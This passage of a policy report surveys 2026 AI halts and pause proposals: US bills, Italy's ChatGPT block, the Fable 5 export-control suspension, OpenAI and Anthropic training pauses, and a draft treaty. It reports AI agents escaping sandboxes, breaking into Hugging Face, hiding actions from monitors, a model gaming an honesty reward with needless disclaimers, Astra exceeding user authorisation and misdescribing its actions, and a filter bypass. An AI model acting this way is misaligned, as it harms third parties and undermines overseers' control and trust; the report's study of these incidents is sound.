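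The separate pause on advanced AI would reach much further. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, which the European Union also uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Companies passed that threshold in 2023. Like the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, this pause could end once officials adopt a procedure, without anyone first having to show how to make advanced AI safe. Those officials would work in a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would last until Congress repealed it.

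Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as an order to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The Los Angeles Times reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought the current course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. His view goes well beyond what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for as a group.

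In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Sanders answers the charge of alarmism by saying he would rather be an alarmist than "a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel". Like the case for fire insurance, the comparison relies on the idea that ignoring a real danger is much worse than guarding against a false one. It doesn't help anyone decide how much a pause is worth, because a father can usually stay awake without giving up much.

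British lawmakers also have a bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the efforts in both countries to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

### Voluntary promises and a new Congress

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump made clear in a speech to the United Nations that he opposed slowing AI down. "We will only encourage superintelligence", he said. He seems to have meant AI in general, since he announced in the same speech that American government documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super".

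A week later he and a group of technology executives agreed on a voluntary accord that created no binding federal rules. According to El Balad's summary, independent bodies would evaluate the companies' models, and the companies would meet regularly to work out best practices. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of people wanted the government to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The accord adopted the popular idea of outside checks but relied on companies that most people distrusted to comply voluntarily.

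In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Common Dreams reports that Sanders urged the new majority to pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence and stop data centre construction. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, also called for a pause and a ban, and said action couldn't wait until 2027.

The election makes hearings and votes more likely, but a law is still a long way off. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in January will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both houses. Landes adds that some Democrats may not support 20-year prison sentences.

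The break-ins changed what politicians talked about within days, as the hopeful side would expect, but Congress had not passed either bill four months later, as Soares would expect. It is too early to call his prediction correct, because the law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill took about 17 months. A law that took as long after the break-ins would pass at the end of 2027. Gan's main scenario allows 18 months for reaching the most advanced AI at full speed, so a response at the normal pace of politics might come too late.

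### When fear of AI lands on data centres

Americans have been much readier to restrict the data centres that house AI computers. Landes, citing figures from the technology site Tom's Hardware, reports that communities voted on about 45 data-centre measures in the November elections and passed about 33 that restricted them. These approximate, second-hand counts don't show how much computing power the measures affected, and a company that loses a vote in one town can often build in another.

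According to Landes, the voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The votes are therefore poor evidence that people want to stop AI research. The companies could satisfy many of these voters by paying for their own power supply and building somewhere quieter, neither of which would make AI safer. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises from companies about power supply and infrastructure costs.

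Sanders's data-centre bill has the same target but a different rationale. The Senate received it as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, and referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) begins its findings with experts' warnings about "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. People who fear extinction can vote for the same moratorium as people worried about their electricity bills, which makes it easier to start, but the two groups would disagree about when to end it.

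A moratorium on construction would not address much of what the first group fears. Companies could keep training models on the chips they already have, and no one would have to do alignment research. The moratorium would also restrict computing for harmless purposes such as medical research. If it lasted for years, though, it would limit how large new models could become, so people who think scale is the main danger might accept these restrictions on other uses.

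The Institute for Progress fears that disruption from AI could provoke a backlash and produce "poorly-reasoned policy measures", such as a broad ban on new data centres. It wants officials to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If a company crossed that line, the government would encourage it to move people and chips into safety research or into applying existing AI. AI might still improve much faster under this plan than it does today, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks the present pace is too dangerous. The institute also wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres, so it would oppose such a ban even without a crisis.

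Its advice to prepare early is sound whichever policy one prefers, because if Birkland is right, the next serious incident will mostly help people who already have a proposal. Proposals in 2026 included a moratorium on data centres and a kill switch that would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

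## AI systems and training runs that were actually stopped

While Congress debated its bills, others had already stopped AI systems. An Italian privacy regulator did so in 2023, and the American government in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their own work more than once in 2026.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, the president of Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The full authority ratified it on April 8, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI responded by blocking all Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted.

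The authority complained that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their information and had no legal basis for gathering so much of it to train its algorithms, according to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023). ChatGPT had also suffered a data breach on March 20. The authority added that the chatbot gave false information about people and that nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI had set 13 as the minimum age. Most of these complaints were easy to check, and none concerned a loss of control over AI.

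Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* then announced that the authority would suspend the block if OpenAI made certain changes by April 30. OpenAI had to explain what it did with people's data, let them object to its use in training and ask users their age. Access returned on April 28 on the basis of promised changes. OpenAI said it had no technical means of correcting false statements about people, so it offered to delete them on request, and the authority accepted this. The authority's decision on the original complaints, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), came 19 months after the block began.

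During those four weeks, OpenAI kept training models and serving users in other countries. The block gave economists a rare chance to measure what people lose when an AI product suddenly becomes unavailable.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared the change in Italians' output with the change in other European countries, so that anything affecting both groups would cancel out. Before Italy blocked ChatGPT, the two groups had worked at much the same rate through the day. As a check, the economists also looked at activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a colleague to a project, which the block should not have affected.

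Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, internet searches and traffic data showed a jump in the use of tools to bypass the block, such as Tor, which hides a user's location. The economists concluded that people adapted quickly and that adapting was disruptive.

A fall of half is far too large to reflect what a four-month-old chatbot ordinarily contributed, and later work supports this. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, uses different measures and finds that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares Italy with France and Portugal before, during and after the block, estimates that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by about 6 per cent.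 The three results are not fully consistent, but they all suggest that the lasting loss was much smaller than the first two days implied.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It gave the same model with fewer filters, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected partners who defend computer systems. On June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

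The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's filters. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government evidently feared that attackers could now use the hacking skills the filters were supposed to block. Restricting foreigners was an odd remedy, since an American criminal could have used the same method.

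Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the Amazon report was almost no evidence that Fable had made attackers more capable. But the finding comes from the company whose product the government had suspended. The government's side is harder to establish. Spokes.wiki's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a second-hand summary of a news report, mentions only that the White House adviser David Sacks expected the suspension to be temporary and hoped Anthropic would fix the problem.

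Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought both were extraordinarily strong. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and access returned the next day.

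Of the cases here, this is the closest to a fear-driven government halt. Officials acted within days on the basis of one report, before anyone had established how much it mattered, which took about two weeks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. The order applied to two finished models and did not stop companies from training new ones.

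### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had withdrawn a model from its own staff before the summer's break-ins became public. The company had built it to work on a problem for a long time, and found that it often looked for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and asked. In one case it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. The company later restored limited access with new controls and said it had seen no serious evasion since, according to IT Brief UK.

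In early July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found ways to reach the internet and shared them on an improvised message board. Their activity caused an outage. According to OpenAI, the security team opened an incident on July 5, closed a route it had found, rebuilt the affected system and let the evaluations resume. This first stop ended once the system was working again, before anyone understood what the agents were doing. About a week later, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

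OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and then stopped several things for different lengths of time. It describes them in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- It immediately stopped frontier models in its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let this work resume case by case.
- For two weeks it paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, on its latest models intended for release.
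- It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, while it did smaller runs and looked for more evidence that the models would behave.

Forlini reported that other research and product work continued. Reinforcement learning was a sensible stage to pause, because models at this stage may have access to tools and networks while being rewarded for finishing the task. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18, after it had ended.

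The attack was a documented incident, but the longer hold also rested on OpenAI's fear that Astra, its next model, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. That ability defines OpenAI's Critical level. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

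OpenAI confirmed the suspicion on September 1, concluding in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. During testing, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had already restarted the large run on August 28, and it released Astra on September 3. Confirming the danger did not prolong the halt, because OpenAI had made the end of the halt depend on better safeguards, not on how dangerous the model was.

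OpenAI justified the restart and the release mostly with its own tests. In one, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for those targets in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for hacking help, against 59 per cent for Sol. These are large improvements, but Astra still gave in to about one disguised request in twelve, so someone who kept trying would sometimes succeed.

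The U.K. AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's own figures suggested the opposite, but the two sets of tests posed different problems, so both results can be correct. OpenAI's safeguards also include monitoring the model's reasoning. According to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, some outside experts thought Astra's design could hasten the day when people can no longer monitor models this way.

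### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were supposed to be practising on simulated targets, but an outside evaluator had left the internet connected by mistake. In August the U.K. AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests.

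Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. It also paused the reinforcement-learning environments it considered riskier for several weeks. An *environment* here is a set of tasks, the software setting in which the model attempts them, and the rules for scoring it.

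The tests resumed under new rules, which included requiring evaluators to check before every run that the internet was off and to tell the model which targets it could attack. Most of the training had resumed by August 31, with software that detects a model trying to escape. Some environments stayed closed until a person had reviewed them or an improved version of the software was ready. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that the company hadn't said when outside tests would resume, but Anthropic's post says they had already resumed. A critical commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, judges the training pause to be smaller than OpenAI's.

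Anthropic had already made three less publicised stops that year. In February it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. In April it said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Also in April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were building environments faster than they could check them. During the freeze it found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments and restored those only after repairing them.

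The freeze is a good example of a halt with a purpose. The company knew what it was looking for and could tell when an environment was fixed, and each repaired one had to pass a new review. Some faulty environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To test whether such faults matter, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then put it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked other simulated systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is fairly strong evidence that bad environments can produce the behaviour people feared, although Anthropic doesn't claim that they caused all of it. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release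 checks had not alerted it to misalignment this severe.

### Eleven days in September

On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The agent was trying to identify the writer of a blog post, and no one seems to have been harmed. OpenAI took the incident seriously because it had judged the training safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded.

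The monitors raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a person was looking at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, well past the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a review then found other agents that had reached outside services in similar ways, and the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of these incidents.

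OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, which was a broader halt than the August pause. Before lifting it, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own defences to look for others, according to the condition quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The model that had escaped would never resume training.

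OpenAI used teams of AI agents for those attacks. The agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated in ways the isolation was meant to prevent. The company fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on October 1. According to a statement quoted by The Tribune, it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The statement does not rule out routes that would take more effort. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, The Straits Times reported.

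The pause had therefore been over for two months by December 2026. The public did not learn that it had ended until October 23, so for three weeks anyone who cited OpenAI as a company that had stopped training its best models was unknowingly out of date.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

News broke on September 28, during the September pause, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The reason was different from the one behind the pause. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised without asking, and it described its actions less accurately than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint, it was not the model that had escaped on September 20.

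Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI had tried to make the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and a model that persists is also more likely to push past a limit. The model failed a test that the company had set before release, so the halt was closer to ordinary quality control, applied to an unusual product, than to a reaction driven by fear. But OpenAI both set the standard and measured the model against it, and neither Rai nor Mint reports a release date or a published score that would allow the model's release.

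### Incidents, failed tests and fear

| Halt | Ground | What stopped | How long | Who judged that it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT in Italy, 2023** | Breaches of data protection rules | Use of ChatGPT in one country | Four weeks | The regulator |
| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026** | A report of a way past the filters | All use of two models | 18 days | The government |
| **OpenAI's release-bound models, summer 2026** | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI |
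| **OpenAI's largest run** | The attack, and suspicions about Astra | One planned training run | Until August 28 | OpenAI |
| **Anthropic's riskier environments** | Break-ins during evaluations | Part of reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some | Anthropic |
| **OpenAI's top models, September 2026** | An agent's escape during training | Training, evaluation and use with tools | 11 days | OpenAI |
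| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | A failed internal test | One release | No published end | OpenAI |

Most of these halts began with something that had demonstrably gone wrong, and fear mattered more in deciding how far to extend them. The break-ins Anthropic reported happened during evaluations, but it also paused training, where it had reported none. OpenAI caught one escaping agent on September 20 and stopped all its most capable models. In each case, people reasoned that a fault they had found in one place might exist in others, and OpenAI's review in September confirmed that it did.

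The two government halts lasted about as long as the companies' own. Neither Garante Privacy nor the Department of Commerce tried to stop anyone from building more capable AI.

### Restraint or repair work?

Optimists can point out that competition does not make every pause impossible, since the companies did all this while competing hard with one another and without a law requiring it. The measures also took a lot of computing power and staff time. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored, and experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new features, with strict conditions for each team's return to normal work.

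But the pauses were short and covered only some of the work, and the companies decided when to end them. Six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI released Astra, built on what was then its biggest training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". A company whose agents break into other people's systems might also stop to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, a problem it had an interest in fixing whatever it believed about superintelligence.

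The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop a training run, repair something and start again. They provide much less evidence about whether it would stop for years or accept falling behind. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses overlapped, so neither company had much chance to gain on the other. It would be a harder test if a company stopped while its rivals continued, and stayed stopped after losing its lead. None of the pauses in 2026 lasted long enough to test this.

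### What would have happened otherwise

The economists who studied Italy could use French programmers to estimate what Italians would have done with ChatGPT. There is no similar comparison for OpenAI. If it had kept training in August, it might have suffered a far worse attack or none at all.

Incidents after a pause don't show whether it made the systems safer either. The September escape came less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stricter rules, which suggests that the repairs were incomplete, but there might have been more escapes without them. Better monitoring also finds more incidents, so the recorded number can rise while the real number falls. Some incidents are found late. OpenAI discovered only on August 11 that one of its agents had got into an Australian government health portal on June 18, so a safety assessment made in July from known incidents would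 have missed it.

The companies have tried to fill the gap with tests. OpenAI says, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack if they had been switched on. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 faulty environments is better evidence because it compares a model with and without the suspected cause. Outsiders could ask for more comparisons, such as running the same tasks in a simulation under July's and October's safeguards and publishing both results.

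Even that would measure the effect of the repairs, not the pause. A company can improve its monitoring while training continues, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so before the summer. The case for stopping is that the old, faulty runs cannot do damage in the meantime and that staff have time to check properly. Anthropic's month-long freeze supports the second point, since its reviewers had been falling behind until new environments stopped arriving.

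## What a halt has to control

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, it kept the models, the chips, the research and the staff, so it could resume training eleven days later. A country that halted AI would keep all four too. People who cheat on the halt could use them in secret, and everyone else could use them when it ends, even if nobody has solved alignment by then.

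In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty meant to control all of these. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares used to run, and wanted to describe what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly every other country would eventually join, and the halt might last for decades.

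The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes and measures chips in units of one H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| **Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations** | Banned |
| **Training an existing model further with more than 10²³** | Banned |
| **Training with between 10²² and the relevant ban** | Allowed with inspectors' approval, using listed methods |
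| **Training with less than 10²²** | Allowed without approval |
| **Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together** | Allowed only in declared and monitored sites |

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do modest experiments but could not break the main limit quickly. That limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as many operations, and the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill starts at ten times as many. Scher and colleagues call all their figures guesses that need more study.

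### Trained models

A trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the draft's main limit. Developers had published many of them for anyone to download, so no government could recall them. The draft lets people keep using existing models but limits how much further anyone can train them.

Unpublished models are easier to contain. Their owners would have to keep the files inside secure data centres, and inspectors would have to watch those data centres closely. These measures protect against theft, but someone must also monitor what the models do while running.

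The draft relies on existing models being fairly safe to use. In August 2025 it was not obvious that they could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker after the break-ins of 2026 and the Institute for Progress's finding about automated AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that if a dangerous model already exists, a halt must control its use as well as the training of new models. They expect this to be much more invasive and don't know how difficult it would be. A government that adopted their draft today would probably have to add controls on use.

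### Chips

Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre.

Existing chips are harder to control. Under the draft, large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while smaller clusters would move into monitored buildings and their owners would use them remotely. The plan would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s from day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take about two years. This schedule conflicts with the text of the treaty, which gives countries 120 days to find and move every cluster of more than 16 H100s.

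Smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by the time the draft appeared. By the draft's calculations, 100,000 of them together could reach the main limit in under three hours, and 1,000 could reach it in 12 days. Hiding that many chips in one place would be difficult because they use a lot of power, but a government could do it more easily than a private company.

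Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to build superintelligence, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of today's AI, and they concede that they may have struck the wrong balance.

### Published methods and the overhang

Nobody can withdraw a published research paper, so the draft restricts new research. The restrictions would cover research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. American law provides a precedent, since it has treated information about nuclear weapons since 1946 as secret from the moment anyone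 produces it.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a limit on computing would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. Suppose this continues throughout a halt that limits only the number of operations. After *t* years, a training run at the limit is worth

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

operations with the methods people had at the start.

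| Years into the halt | What a run at the limit is worth | Time in which 16 H100s could match a run at the original limit |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| **1** | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| **2** | 9 × 10²⁴ | 12 weeks |
| **3** | 27 × 10²⁴ | 27 days |

After three years, the same legal limit permits 27 times as much effective computing. To keep capability where it was, officials would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²² operations and monitor much smaller clusters. Eventually ordinary home computers might be powerful enough to matter. Scher and his co-authors doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

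The result depends heavily on the assumption that methods keep improving threefold each year. If restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the gain after three years would be only 3.4-fold. A ban on large training runs might itself slow research, because researchers could no longer test new ideas at full scale. Sudden advances are also possible. One estimate equates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about two years of ordinary progress.

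Chips can pile up as well. If the supply quadrupled every year, as in Gan's main scenario, there would be 64 times as many after three years. Combined with better methods, they would provide about 1,700 times the effective computing available at the start.

Most of this would also have happened without a halt, and probably sooner. An overhang is dangerous because developers could use it all at once, leaving people no time to learn from the systems in between. It would be largest after a halt that stopped training but let research and chip production continue. But a halt might discourage companies from buying chips they couldn't use for training, and the draft allows the coalition to limit production. The growth in efficiency has been measured, but the sudden jump at the end of a halt is conjecture, since nobody has ended a long halt on AI.

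### Skilled people

Researchers can't forget what they know, but relatively few know how to build the best models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge.

Under the draft, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. People who reported violations could claim asylum abroad. Banned research would carry penalties, but governments could also offer researchers other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. Most researchers want a legal job, so this would probably keep most of them from doing banned research.

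The draft treaty might not stop a handful of people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers. The draft acknowledges that such a group would be hard to find. The group's work could also make the treaty useless, because limits on AI chips don't help against a method that needs few of them.

### Inspections, sanctions and force

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's executive council, and each would have a veto. If a country suspected a secret site, the council could order an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council could order one only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. To check on each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies and on regular access to the sites the other had declared.

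Countries would respond to violations with sanctions first. If those failed, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb data centres, including those of countries that never signed. The draft cites the cyberattack and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. This goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea left that treaty before it tested a bomb, and sanctions did not stop its programme.

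These measures might deter a small country. It is much harder to see how America and China could use them against each other, since both have nuclear weapons. The treaty between them would depend mainly on each continuing to believe that superintelligence was too dangerous to build.

### Acting before anyone has shown the danger

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for not waiting. The first, which resembles de Vries's point about testing, is that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a rule based on them might take effect too late. Waiting also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret data centres, which would make a halt harder to check. They also argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure many experts give, would be unacceptable in any other field.

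The claim about chips has the best support, because smugglers have already spread chips and inspectors can't count the ones they don't know about. The claim about prediction is also convincing, but if nobody knows which abilities a given amount of training will produce, there is no way to tell whether a limit of 10²⁴ operations is low enough or needlessly low.

The draft acknowledges its other weaknesses, including the lack of political will for such a treaty in 2025. The treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. The draft argues that racing ahead carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence.

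They also think partial halts would achieve little. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries without global enforcement. These figures date from 2025 and refer to the best models of that time, so they aren't estimates of how long superintelligence would take.

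### Checking that the others have stopped

A year before the draft treaty, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) reviewed how governments could check one another's compliance. It assumed that a cheating government would have plenty of money and expertise. The table gives the paper's assessment of the main methods.

| Method | What it would check | How ready it was |
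|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors and cameras** | Where the chips are | Usable at once, with access to the buildings |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Many kinds of claim | Usable soon, with strong precedents |
| **Limits on data passing between groups of chips** | That chips are running models, not training them | Needed small changes to existing equipment |
| **Repeating some of a data centre's work** | That its records are true | Needed a data centre both sides trusted |
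| **Tamper-proof processors beside the chips** | What the chips are doing | One version needed up to two years of development |
| **Chips that report where they are** | Where the chips are | Needed better security |
| **Secure tests of another country's models** | What the models can do | Basic versions were close, but the tests themselves were poor |

The limit on data would keep connections between groups of chips slow, so people could keep using existing AI but would struggle to train a large new model. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a group of chips answering questions sends out little more than text.

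Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, although most of the methods they studied needed years of work. This is possible because physical access can replace missing technology. If an inspector can stand beside a chip, the chip doesn't have to report its own location. But countries would then have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings.

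Progress since then seems to have been slow. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance in building controls into chips and expected good versions to take another two to five years. Their treaty therefore begins with inspectors on site. If the inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Five groups of harms bear most directly on what a halt controls. The replies in the table come partly from the draft treaty, and the last column draws on cases from earlier sections.

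| Harm | Reply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Too early:** people decide the pause was pointless and refuse a later one | Nobody can identify the last safe moment in advance | Conjecture on both sides |
| **Displaced:** the work moves underground or to less careful countries | Make the halt global and track the chips | Some: Italians quickly found ways around the block on ChatGPT, though they were using AI and not building it |
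| **Militarised:** an exemption for national security moves the work into secret projects | Allow no exemption | Conjecture for AI |
| **Cheated on:** some parties continue in secret, or others accuse them of it | Inspect, and protect whistleblowers | Good: the Soviet Union broke the treaty on biological weapons |
| **Repressive:** enforcing the pause creates powers that a government can abuse | Keep those powers narrow and open to scrutiny | Conjecture, though such abuse has many precedents outside AI |

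The reply about military work is weaker than it looks, because the draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites. Military leaders would probably insist on this, but it gives a government that wants to cheat an obvious place to do so.

A halt can't minimise all of these harms. Strict enforcement makes cheating harder, but it requires more surveillance and leaves nowhere for development to continue if the halt turns out to be a mistake. Bostrom therefore prefers a pause in which the leading company uses its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new authorities and ends when a competitor catches up. But that may happen before the work is finished, and he notes that the leading companies are at most a few months apart. If America and China were level, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest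 data centres were idle.

He also warns of badly designed rules that slow useful applications without reducing the real risk. The gap in the AI Kill Switch Act gives this some support. Other items on his list are more speculative, such as a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources. A pause could also prolong the period in which people face dangers that better AI might have reduced. But even a failed campaign for a pause might help by attracting money to safety research.

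### Would alignment research suffer?

In September 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would harm the research it was meant to help. She expected alignment research to enter a "winter" in which progress stalled and false but plausible ideas became orthodoxy, because researchers would have no new evidence to refute them. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and relied mostly on theory, which she thought achieved very little.

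Readers objected that the failure of earlier theories doesn't show that newer methods work. One argued that training a model to be polite might only teach it to play a nicer character. Others said she had misdescribed the proposal, since they wanted a temporary stop while countries set up lasting international rules. She replied that those rules were unlikely to come about, which would leave only a partial pause with all its side effects.

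*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, takes the opposite view. Safety research takes time, and developers will fail if they don't have enough of it at each stage to make the next one safe. This is compatible with Belrose's point about evidence. Researchers need both capable models and enough time to study them, and the dispute is about which is scarcer.

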